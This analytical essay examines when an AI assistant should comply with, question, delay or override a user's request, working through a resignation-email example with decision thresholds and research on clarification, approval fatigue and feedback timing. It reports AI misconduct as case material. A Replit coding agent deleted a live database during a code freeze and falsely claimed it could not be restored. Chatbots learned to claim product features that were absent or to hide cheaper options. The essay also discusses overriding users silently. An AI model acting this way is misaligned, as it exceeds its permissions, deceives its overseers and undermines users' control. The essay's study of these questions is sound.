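The argument does protect people from having something imposed on them that they never asked for. An assistant would face a similar choice if researchers asked it for permission to use its user's emails in a study. If it couldn't reach the user and had no idea what she would say, it should decline.

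The resignation email is different. Holding it can harm her, and if her notice has to arrive before midnight, holding it could harm her as much as sending it. Neither choice uses her for other people's benefit, unless the assistant is holding the email to spare its developer a complaint. She has asked for the email to go out and has not agreed to a delay. The burden argument could still support holding it if a regretted resignation is bad enough, but the rights argument supports sending it.

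### An assistant can't examine its user

When the psychiatrists in Kane and colleagues' study were unsure of a judgment, they could improve it by visiting the patient repeatedly, asking the family whether the decision was in character, comparing what the patient said with what he or she did at home, and sometimes ordering a brain scan. One man on hunger strike gave political reasons, and a psychiatrist discovered that he had delusions of persecution only after several assessments. In another case, a priest confirmed that an elderly man who refused painkillers was following his faith rather than showing signs of psychosis.

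An assistant usually has only text. It may be able to search old emails, but it can't see the user's face or phone her sister. Text can make someone's judgment look better or worse than it is. The psychiatrists described patients with brain damage who could "talk a good game" but could not do what they said they would. Conversely, a furious email may come from someone whose judgment is fine.

When evidence is poor, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the assistant could estimate ability on the same scale from 0 to 100, but with a standard deviation of 30 points instead of 10. If it had to be 95% sure that a user's ability was at least 50 before following a serious request, it would override anyone with an estimated score below about 99, which is almost everyone. If it instead had to be 95% sure that her ability was below 50 before overriding her, she would have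 to score about 1 or lower to be overridden, and almost no one would. A doctor can reduce the uncertainty by testing again, but an assistant often can't. Demanding clearer evidence, which looked like the milder way of raising the bar, could therefore be very harsh on the assistant's users.

Presuming that users are competent avoids that result. The presumption is also reasonable because most adults who give an assistant instructions are competent, so even a worrying message will often come from someone who is. Den Hartogh adds that people can treat one another as equals only if they start from this presumption.

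The sliding scale also needs a measure of risk. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, argues that doctors should measure it by the patient's own values. He imagines a magician who asks a surgeon to amputate his hand although he still dreams of performing full time. The operation is very risky by his own values, so he faces a high bar. The bar is low for a woman who has wanted a leg amputated for years and has tried living on crutches. By the same standard, resigning is a small risk for a user who has planned it for a year and a large one for a user who loves her job. Roberts's psychiatrist interviews the patient to find out which kind he is, but an assistant sees the same resignation email from either user.

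Roberts also distinguishes between checking whether a patient is competent, blocking her temporarily and blocking her permanently. He allows checks and short delays while a doctor is finding out whether she is competent. Once she has shown that she is, he thinks she has a right against all three, because people care when their plans happen as well as whether they happen. Holding the email overnight is a temporary block, and it would be easier to justify if the assistant used the time to check something rather than just waiting for the user's mood to change.

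The psychiatrists agree that higher stakes call for more careful assessment, and this principle is easier to apply to AI assistants than the sliding scale itself. Before sending a resignation, an assistant can reread the message, look up the notice period and check when the bonus is due, which it wouldn't do for a lunch invitation. But if the user has been planning to resign for a year and never wrote it down, the assistant has to ask her to find that out.

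## Asking first, and what a question cannot settle

The user with the resignation email is awake and holding her phone, so the assistant can ask whether she wants to send it tonight. It can also mention the bonus and wait for her reply. On one view, an assistant that has doubts should ask, warn the user or begin with a step she can undo, and if it does, it will rarely have to choose between wrongful override and wrongful compliance.

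### Three actions and two thresholds

Horvitz adds dialog to his analysis as a third option. Asking is usually better than acting if the user doesn't have the guessed goal, but usually worse if she does. The expected utility of asking is a third straight line, and the points where it crosses the other two give the pair of thresholds that his scheduling program LookOut used. For the override problem, this means complying when p is low, asking when p is in the middle and overriding only when p is high.

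Suppose asking a question does the user 2 points of harm in time and irritation, and her answer always shows whether she would stand by the request. If p is the probability that she would not, complying has an expected harm of 40 × p and overriding has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − p). Complying is better than asking when p is below 0.05, and overriding is better than asking when p is above 0.8.

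| Retraction probability | Cost of complying | Cost of asking | Cost of overriding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.2 | 2 | 9.7 | Comply |
| 0.155 | 6.2 | 2 | 8.45 | Ask |
| 0.3 | 12 | 2 | 7 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 36 | 2 | 1 | Override |

The request with a 15.5% chance of retraction is the one the 90%-accurate detector flagged. When the assistant could only comply or override, its best choice was to ignore the detector and send the email. Now that it can also ask, it should ask about flagged requests, which makes the detector useful. If the assistant asks about the 116 flagged requests in every 1,000 and complies with the rest, it loses 232 points on questions and 80 on the two regretted requests that the detector missed, for a total of 312. It would lose 800 by complying with everything and 2,000 by asking about everything.

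If asking a question loses q points, the assistant should ask when p is between q / C_c and 1 − q / C_o. This range narrows from both ends as q rises, and closes when q reaches C_o × C_c / (C_o + C_c), which is 8 in the email case. Both limits then equal 0.2, the old override threshold, so asking a question that loses 8 points or more is never better than deciding without asking.

Autonomy harm strengthens the case for asking, because a question leaves the decision with the user. If an override does a points of harm to her autonomy, its total harm is at least a, even if she would certainly have retracted the request. A reliable question is therefore always better than an override when a is more than 2. People who disagree about whether a is 10 or 40 can still agree that the assistant should ask.

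### When people ask

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, studied how people make this choice. Their model uses *expected regret*, which is how much someone expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. For the resignation email, this is the smaller of the expected losses from complying and overriding. It is 6.2 points for the flagged request and reaches its maximum of 8 at p = 0.2. An assistant that asks whenever expected regret exceeds the loss from asking will use the same limits of 0.05 and 0.8.

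In the first experiment, 125 participants chose how to answer questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only one kind of drink or ask what the customer wanted. Not knowing the customer's taste made them more likely to list everything if there were four drinks, and more likely to ask if there were eight.

In the second experiment, 120 participants read instructions, such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. They rated how likely they would be to ask which cabinet, and how likely they would be to open one without asking. A second option raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, and a third made no further difference. Willingness to act without asking fell with each added option. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised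 the rating for asking by only about 4 points.

These results fit a threshold for asking, but they don't show where it lies. With two cabinets, a guess may be wrong half the time, far above the 5% doubt at which the assistant should start asking about the email. Tsvilodub and colleagues also did not vary the cost of asking. The friend presumably knows where the pots are, but the user may not know at 11 pm how she will feel in the morning.

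### Scarce attention

Asking a question has a greater downside when many agents need answers from the same person. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that each lack one detail, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. An agent can search old records for the detail, do other work or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

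They compared several policies on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Always asking and never searching cost 6.3% more than the best possible policy when the person was always available, and 60.1% more when the person was available only a quarter of the time. Their own policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by relying on the same person. It came within 0.07% of the best possible policy on average, and cost 18% to 31% less than three simple rules for when to ask.

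Even when a person's attention is scarce, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking at once, because it can work while it waits. In one example, an extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer a question from 50% to 75%, yet asking sooner is still the best choice. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an assistant uses someone's attention.

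The assistant handling the resignation email can look up the bonus date and the notice period. It should save its question for what only the user knows, such as whether she has been planning to resign for a year. It should ask while she is still on her phone and can answer.

In Wang and colleagues' model, agents never act on a guess, so an unanswered question only delays the task. But the user's notice may have to arrive before midnight, and she may fall asleep without answering. LookOut withdrew an unanswered question after a while and did nothing, but here doing nothing would override her request. The assistant could avoid this by telling her that it will send the email before the deadline unless she stops it.

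### Questions that change nothing

Some questions are pointless because every answer leads to the same action. If the user has already accepted another job and given the new employer a start date, the assistant doesn't need to ask whether she is angry tonight.

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognize such cases. One of their examples is a group choosing an apartment, with one preference missing. If the same apartment is best whatever the missing preference is, the model should choose it. If the best apartment depends on the preference, the model should ask. If no apartment fits both the budget and the commute, asking about preferences won't help, and the model should propose the least disruptive permitted change to the requirements.

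The 4,320 tasks came in pairs that looked alike, but only one task in each pair called for a question or a change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks that called for a question or a change, so it failed on about 14% of those tasks and less than 1% of the others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors on these tasks (468 of 551).

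The errors depended partly on the prompt. In a separate set of task pairs with closely matched wording and structure, GPT-6 Astra got both tasks right in 76.7% of pairs, and in 98.3% when the prompt specified what each kind of answer had to contain. Developers may therefore be able to reduce needless questions without retraining a model.

These were puzzles with exact solutions, and Li and colleagues counted every needless question as an error, however minor. In the email case, a needless question loses 2 points and a regretted resignation loses 40, so an assistant should sometimes ask even when the answer will probably be "send it". Still, the results suggest that current models tend to ask too many questions rather than too few, at least on problems like these.

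### Preferences that do not exist yet

A person can't report a preference she hasn't formed. *ACCORD* (2026) tests how well agents deal with this in 100 online shopping and 100 travel scenarios, with a language model playing the user. Some of the user's preferences are fixed but unstated, some are flexible and some are impossible to satisfy. Others are *triggered*, meaning they form only when the agent shows the user something relevant. For example, a runner may want shoes with carbon-fibre plates only after the agent mentions a pair, because she didn't know they existed.

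The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in less than 30% of scenarios. In the shopping scenarios, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on fixed but unstated preferences, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on triggered ones. Telling the models to consider their uncertainty before each step didn't reliably help. Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest model, asked so many questions under this instruction that it completed 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7%.

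The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The low scores on triggered preferences also partly reflect the test's rules. The simulated user reveals such a preference only if the agent mentions the exact feature, while real users might volunteer more.

The case of the forgotten bonus is similar. If the assistant asks "Are you sure?", the user will say yes, because the question doesn't remind her of the bonus. If it says "Your bonus is due on Friday, and only to staff who haven't given notice", she may prefer to wait. A warning can therefore help when an open question doesn't, but only if the assistant has worked out which fact matters. Neither will help with a preference she forms three months later, after failing to find another job.

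### An answer given at 11 pm

Reminding her about the bonus can immediately correct a mistake, but it may not calm her down. Her answer shows only what she wants now. The users who would regret the email may also be the ones most likely to insist on it, as in the off-switch game.

Suppose again that when the assistant asks, users who mean to resign always confirm, but only some of those who would regret resigning change their minds. The assistant sends the email whenever the user confirms, and asking still subtracts 2 points.

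| Share of users with later regrets who reconsider when asked | Range of p in which asking is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 to 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.07 to 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.1 to 0.27 |
| 25% or less | None |

The assistant should still ask about the flagged request, at p = 0.155, if about a third of these users would reconsider. But if p is 0.3 and half of them would reconsider, asking has an expected loss of 8, compared with 7 for overriding without asking. Adding an autonomy harm of 10 raises the expected loss from overriding to 17, which makes asking the better choice.

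The formula also has an awkward implication once she answers. Suppose p is 0.3 and only one in five of the users who would regret the email reconsiders when asked. A user who confirms still has about a 26% chance of regret, which is above the original threshold of 20%. If the formula counts no harm to autonomy, it implies that the assistant should hold her email even though she has just repeated her instruction. Her answer would then make no difference, and the assistant would have given her only the appearance of a choice. An assistant should ask only if it is ready to follow the answer, and otherwise it should openly refuse.

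There is little evidence on how many people reconsider. The closest is *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), an experiment that prompted people to think again when they were about to post something offensive. They cancelled 9% of the tweets and revised 22%, and 37% of the revisions were less offensive, so the prompt led people to cancel or soften about 17% of the tweets. This isn't the share in the table, because the experiment did not establish how many posters would have regretted their tweets. If only a third would have, 17% could be about half of the regrets.

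### Questions that steer

People who received the prompts in *Reconsidering Tweets* also later posted offensive material less often. The experimenters wanted that effect, but it shows that asking people a question can change their behavior as well as get an answer. Some people may have remembered their own standards, and others may have felt watched.

An assistant can steer its user in the same way. "Do you want this to go tonight or at 8 am?" is fairly neutral, while "Are you sure you want to throw away your job?" is an argument. Neither is an override, because she can still say "tonight". But if the assistant keeps asking until she gives in, the result is the same as an override, even though she nominally agreed.

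In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of how people control AI agents, the prompts describe each proposed action without recommending approval. Neutral wording reduces a prompt's influence on the user's decision but can't remove it completely. If an assistant asks only about emails it expects the user to regret, the user will soon learn that a question means the assistant disapproves. Asking about every email would hide the assistant's opinion but require many more questions.

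### Prompts that people stop reading

People also get used to questions and stop reading them, which researchers call *confirmation fatigue* or approval fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from software agents that ask permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding assistant approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

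A more worrying result comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The testers were also working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than on their own projects.

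Independent work supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who repeatedly review code written by AI agents, and found that they approved more of it over time while commenting 28% less. The reviewers whose approval rose most tended to cut their comments most. The paper interprets this as habit, though it can't rule out that some reviewers checked less because they had good reason to trust the code. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read them carefully.

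*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports about agents. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. So some users approve harmful actions without reviewing them, and others approve them because the prompt doesn't show the harm.

The detector in the email case would create this habit. Of the 116 questions it prompts, 98 go to users who would stand by their requests, so the usual answer is "yes, send it". If users caught their own regrettable emails as rarely as the testers caught dangerous commands, asking would never be worthwhile, because they would catch fewer than 25% of them. That comparison is probably too pessimistic, since a question about resigning is rare and obviously important, unlike the fiftieth request to run a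 command. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans its assistant proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people evidently don't approve everything by reflex.

An assistant can keep its questions useful by asking fewer of them and making clear what is at stake. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. Under this approach, the assistant would ask about the resignation but not about a lunch invitation, even if the user were equally likely to retract either.

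### Cooling-off delays

Waiting until morning can show whether a user still wants what they asked for at 11 pm, which a question that night cannot. The tribunal in *Kwik-Fit* recommended that employers wait, and some of the psychiatrists who assessed angry patients postponed their judgments for the same reason.

A delay helps only if it lasts long enough for her to change her mind. Suppose the assistant holds the email for ten minutes, a user who means to resign loses 1 point from the wait, and one in five of the users who would regret sending it cancels in that time. The hold is then better than sending the email at once when p is above about 0.11. Holding it until morning would catch more regrets, but a user who means to resign would lose 10 points. A short hold does little harm, but it mostly catches slips and second thoughts, not anger that takes a night's sleep to fade.

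Whether a delay overrides the user depends on what she asked for and what she agreed to. She told the assistant to send the email immediately, so holding it without her agreement overrides her, even if the hold lasts only ten minutes and she can cancel it with one tap. If she had written only "send this to my manager", with no time given, a ten-minute wait could be an ordinary way of doing what she asked. But a wait that makes her miss a deadline she cares about overrides her, however she worded the request.

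The simplest way to avoid overriding her is to offer the delay by asking, "Shall I send it now, or at 8 am unless you cancel?" She may find a cooling-off period easier to accept than a suggestion that she shouldn't resign. If she chooses 8 am, the assistant is following her request by waiting, and if she says "now", it should send the email.

She can also agree to a delay in advance. Horvitz let LookOut's users set a fixed delay before it offered its services, and an email program can let people set one for outgoing mail. A standing rule means fewer prompts and lets her decide while calm. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* warns that a permission set earlier may not suit a later situation. A user who set a 10 pm rule because of arguments with her sister may not have been thinking of a notice deadline. If she now says "ignore the rule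 and send it", the assistant has two conflicting instructions from her, and holding the email respects her agreement only if she meant the rule to bind her at moments like this.

### Doing the reversible part first

In *staged execution*, the assistant does the parts of a task that are easy to undo and checks with the user before doing the part that isn't. This follows one of Horvitz's principles, that when a program is uncertain, it should favor "doing less" but doing it correctly. LookOut did this when it showed a whole week instead of guessing the day.

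*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that current agents typically carry out a task from start to finish and that users inspect only the final result. If the task is to email a resignation, the user sees the email only after her manager has received it.

Suppose the user had asked the assistant to handle her whole departure. It could look up her notice period, work out her last day, draft a handover note and prepare the letter before checking with her. This saves her time even if she decides to stay. It can also bring out the triggered preferences that *ACCORD* found hard to elicit. When she sees the letter next to her last day and the bonus she would lose, she may notice something that no question would have uncovered. If findings from coding apply here, one check on the complete plan may also get more attention than a dozen prompts about its parts.

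Staging helps much less with her actual request, because the email is already written and only needs to be sent. The assistant could instead ask her manager for a meeting tomorrow, which would be easier to take back than a resignation. But doing that without her agreement would be an altered execution, and it might alert her manager.

Her answer at a checkpoint also has to apply beyond the step she was asked about. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused an agent several permissions, watched it continue by another route, and was unsure whether it was still keeping to the limit they had tried to set. If the user tells her assistant not to send the resignation tonight, she probably doesn't want it to submit the same notice through the company's staff website either. But she may still want the handover note, and the assistant can ask about that in the morning because it doesn't need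 the answer at 11 pm.

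## Which error is noticed and can be undone

An assistant that holds the resignation email at 11 pm can still send it at 8 am, but it can't take back an email it has already sent. This is the main argument for treating wrongful override as the safer error. If the assistant refuses and the user meant what she wrote, she will see the refusal and lose a few minutes repeating the request or sending the email herself. The Interlisp manual similarly defended DWIM's wrong guesses on the grounds that the user could interrupt and undo them.

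The argument works only if she finds out about the override while she can still do something about it, and if the override destroys nothing.

### Noticing and repair

The cost of an error depends on the chance that the person notices it (n), the cost of repairing it if she does (r), and the full loss if she doesn't (L):

Expected cost of the error = n × r + (1 − n) × L

Suppose the user loses 6 points from a wrongful override if she notices it, because she has to read the assistant's message and send the email from her phone. If she doesn't notice, she goes on believing that she has resigned and loses the full 46 points.

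If the assistant announces the override, she might notice it 90% of the time and miss it the other 10% because she has already put her phone away. C_o is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 46 = 10, the figure used for the email so far. If the assistant overrides her silently and she notices only 10% of the time, C_o is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 46 = 42. With C_c still at 40, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 42/82, or about 0.51.

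| Chance that she notices | C_o | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 26 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 42 | 0.51 |

At p = 0.3, holding the email openly is still better than sending it (an expected loss of 7 against 12), but holding it silently is worse, with an expected loss of 29.4. The assistant should hold the email only if she would notice at least about 72% of the time. These figures, like the others for the email, are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

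Keeping C_c at 40 overstates the benefit of the silent override. A user who would have retracted the request still wakes up thinking she has resigned, and is miserable until she learns otherwise. If that misery counts as 10 points of harm, the silent override is only 30 points better for her than compliance, and the threshold rises to 42/72, or about 0.58. So the developers' rules against silently weakened work also make sense even without counting any harm to autonomy or loss of trust.

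An announced override can still be almost as bad as a silent one if she is unlikely to see the message and act in time. In the earlier example where her notice had to arrive before midnight, holding the email did 40 points of harm. The formula gives that figure if there is only a 15% chance that she sees the assistant's message and sends the email within the hour.

Also, repeating the request fixes the error only if the assistant complies the second time. If it still thinks she will regret the email, it may refuse again, and she may have no other practical way to send it. So n should be the chance that she notices the error and can repair it.

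### After the email has gone

If the assistant sends a resignation email that the user regrets, she will almost certainly notice the error, because her manager will reply. But she may not be able to undo it, because she needs her employer's consent to withdraw her resignation.

Suppose the harm to her is 50 points if she loses the job and 10 points, from embarrassment, if she gets it back. If there is a one in four chance that she asks and her employer agrees, C_c is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 40. If a more forgiving employer raises that chance to three in four, C_c falls to 20 and the threshold for an announced override rises from 0.2 to 0.33. An assistant with evidence that her employer lets people change their minds therefore has less reason to hold the email.

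For some requests, such as the earlier one to book the last seat on a flight, wrongful compliance is the easier error to repair.

Regret can also come long after the assistant's part in the decision. If the user has had no job offers after three months, she knows things have gone badly, but she will probably blame the job market or herself, so she has little reason to tell the assistant. Noticing the bad result gives her a chance to repair it, but the developer can learn from the case only if she connects the result to the assistant and reports it.

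### Regret in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this kind of regret in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were studying *disempowerment*, which they define as what happens when a conversation makes a user's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values.

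A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on their potential for each kind of disempowerment, from none to severe. The researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to group and summarize the flagged conversations, so they could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

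The category closest to the override problem is *action distortion*, where a user hands over a personal decision or action, for example by asking Claude for a breakup message and sending it as written. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 6,000 conversations had severe potential for action distortion, compared with 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs. Mild potential was much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

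These rates are rough. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

The study also mostly measures potential harm. If a user asks Claude to script every message to her partner, the conversation can count as potentially disempowering even if she never regrets sending one. To find *actualized* cases, the researchers looked for signs within the conversation that the user had, for example, acted on a false belief or regretted an action. They found actualized action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, and actualized belief distortion in 0.048%, or about 720.

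In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, usually to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once and made comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some had damaged a relationship or been blocked.

These cases may not all be clear examples of wrongful compliance. People asked for a message, got one and regretted sending it, but they sent it themselves, and some seem to have been following Claude's advice rather than a plan of their own. Persuading someone to send a message is a different mistake from sending one they had already decided on. The complaint "You made me do stupid things" is at least as much about bad advice as about obedience.

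The study probably misses most regrets because the researchers examined each conversation separately. A regret counted only if the user came back to the same conversation and expressed it, which favors regrets that arrive within minutes. The figures would not include someone who regretted a message a week later and told a friend. Most users who had adopted false beliefs continued to believe them, so they hadn't noticed an error.

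So people do not reliably notice or report the harm done when an assistant goes along with them. But Sharma and colleagues did not count wrongful overrides, so their figures can't show which error is more common or which users notice more often.

### Ratings given too early

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential.

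For actualized action distortion, the share was well below average. The two results come from different sets of conversations, so they don't show that users liked a conversation and later changed their minds, although Anthropic's summary makes it sound that way by describing a reversal. Many conversations counted as actualized because the user expressed regret in them, which almost guarantees low ratings. Sharma and colleagues give the same explanation. Ratings were also low for actualized distortion of value judgments, although the researchers had found no such cases in the December sample.

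Actualized distortion of beliefs had above-average ratings. In those conversations users had adopted a false belief, and often did not know it.

The ratings don't show that people prefer disempowering replies to the alternatives. Only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Training also doesn't automatically reward the replies users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues used a *preference model*, which scores replies during training, to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. This didn't change the share of disempowering replies much.

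The user's reaction at 11 pm, whether a thumbs up for sending the email or an angry reply for holding it, is weak evidence about whether the assistant made the right decision.

### The path not taken

Feedback is one-sided because each decision produces only one of the two outcomes. If the assistant sends the user's resignation email, she finds out what resigning is like but not what staying would have been like. If it holds the email and she stays, nobody finds out whether she would have been happier elsewhere.

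An assistant that learns from complaints has a further problem. Users would stand by 98 of the 116 requests that the earlier detector flagged and retract 18, so the true value of p is 15.5% and the assistant should comply. Suppose it instead overrides all 116, announces each override, and counts each one as correct if it draws no complaint.

If 90% of the 98 users notice and complain, the assistant hears from about 88 of them. It counts the other 28 overrides as regrets prevented and estimates p at 24%. This is above the 20% threshold, so it keeps overriding. If it overrides silently and only 10% notice, it hears from about 10 users and estimates p at 92%.

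An assistant that complies with every request makes the opposite mistake. If only half of the 18 users with regrets come back to complain, it estimates p at about 8%. Each policy looks better in the assistant's own records than it is, because users who say nothing count in its favor.

A disclosed delay has an advantage because the assistant can ask the user at 8 am whether she still wants to send the email. But her answer can't show how she would have felt by winter if she had resigned. It may not even show how she would have felt that morning, since someone who still has her job may judge the decision differently from someone who has just given it up.

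A developer could get better evidence by randomly choosing which doubtful emails to hold and which to send, then comparing the results months later. That would mean overriding people to collect data, so they would have to agree beforehand, and people who volunteer may not regret the same things as everyone else.

### Training on hindsight

Another option is to change when evaluators give the judgments used to train models. They usually give them soon after reading a reply. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a model for raising people's expectations, whether or not things turn out well. They instead have another model simulate what happens next, and the evaluator sees that outcome before judging. The simulated result of buying a television depends on the television, not on the chatbot's description of it, so exaggerating doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

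They tested this mainly on shopping. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. Her "true utility" is −1 if she buys a product without the feature and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable product, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by what she paid, so the maximum is 1.

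After training on immediate feedback, the chatbots learned to claim features that the products lacked. One small model, Llama-2-7B, had an average true utility of −0.71 after this training, compared with 0.18 after hindsight training.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on a slightly larger model, half with each kind of training. Each person rated the chatbot after choosing. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep the product or return it.

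| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot.

This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but it comes from small models and simple tasks. During training, a larger language model played both the customer and the evaluator. Its preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, but those scenarios were also about shopping. A customer can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but there is no similar way to check whether a user should resign. Simulating her next morning would give another estimate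 of p, with the same risk of error.

Hindsight also left the feedback one-sided, because participants who bought nothing learned nothing more. If the chatbot had steered one of them away from a suitable product, that person never found out.

Liang and colleagues report a related failure in a chatbot with hindsight training. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. She bought it, and it did what she needed. Because a customer in this training sees only how her own purchase turns out, the chatbot can hide a better option without lowering its rating. When the researchers showed the evaluator full information about every product, ratings and true utility rose together.

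To apply this to overrides, a developer would have to simulate the morning after the assistant sent the email and the morning after it held the email. Training only on regrets about requests the assistant carried out would teach it to override more often, because the data would include no regrets about overrides.

### A deleted database

The overrides discussed so far delay an action or make it milder, but an override can also destroy something. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

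SaaStr's own account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings next to a complaint that the agent had filled a database with fictional people, so it isn't certain which instruction he repeated eleven times. The accounts agree that he had told the agent not to make changes without permission.

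Lemkin quickly noticed the deletion and posted about it on 18 July. The agent falsely told him that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he wrote that "the rollback did work", and he got the data back.

The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent could not access Replit's internal documentation on backups, and its false claim "nearly prevented data recovery". Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the claim.

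An assistant can therefore make an error harder to repair even after the person has noticed it. Suppose the user with the resignation email notices an override 90% of the time, but half the time the assistant wrongly convinces her that it is too late to send the email. Her chance of repairing the error falls to 45%, C_o rises from 10 to 28, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.41. An assistant that announces an override should also tell the user accurately how to reverse it.

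In the Replit case, the agent failed to follow an instruction, but it was not being paternalistic. Nothing suggests that it expected Lemkin to withdraw the freeze. When he questioned it, it wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results, but an explanation that a model generates afterwards is poor evidence of why it acted.

Even so, the case is a good counterexample to the claim that overriding is the reversible choice. Lemkin had asked the agent not to change anything, and if it had complied, he could easily have reversed that by lifting the freeze. The deletion could be undone because Replit kept earlier versions of the database. The same rollback would have restored the data if he had ordered the deletion himself and regretted it.

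Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's current documentation, later changes made during development don't directly modify a published app's live data. Separate databases and reliable backups reduce the loss from both wrongful override and wrongful compliance, even when the agent misjudges what the user wants. SaaStr doubted that Replit's changes would let users enforce a code freeze.

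## What each error does to trust

An assistant may lose some of a user's trust by holding a resignation email she meant to send or by sending one she regrets. If one error damages trust much more than the other, that could be a reason to move the override threshold, because a user who distrusts her assistant may ignore its next good warning or stop using it.

Much of the evidence comes from automated warnings, such as alarms for pilots and drivers. An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a *false alarm*), which resembles a wrongful override, or stay silent when something is wrong (a *miss*), which resembles wrongful compliance. The match isn't exact. An alarm leaves the decision to the person who hears it, so a false alarm is closer to an assistant giving a needless warning than to one holding back an email.

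### Heeding alarms and relying on silence

People can trust an alarm by heeding it when it sounds and by relying on its silence to get on with something else. (Human-factors researchers call the first "compliance", which is unrelated to an assistant complying with a request.) In theory, false alarms should reduce only people's willingness to heed the alarm, and misses should reduce only their willingness to rely on its silence.

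Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had no alarm to help them with the gauge. Others had one that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each faulty alarm was right in 48 of 80 trials.

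As predicted, students with the miss-prone alarm tracked the ball worse because they had to watch the gauge themselves, but they responded to a genuine alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine one, and they tracked the ball worse while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. They also detected failures less accurately than students who had no alarm.

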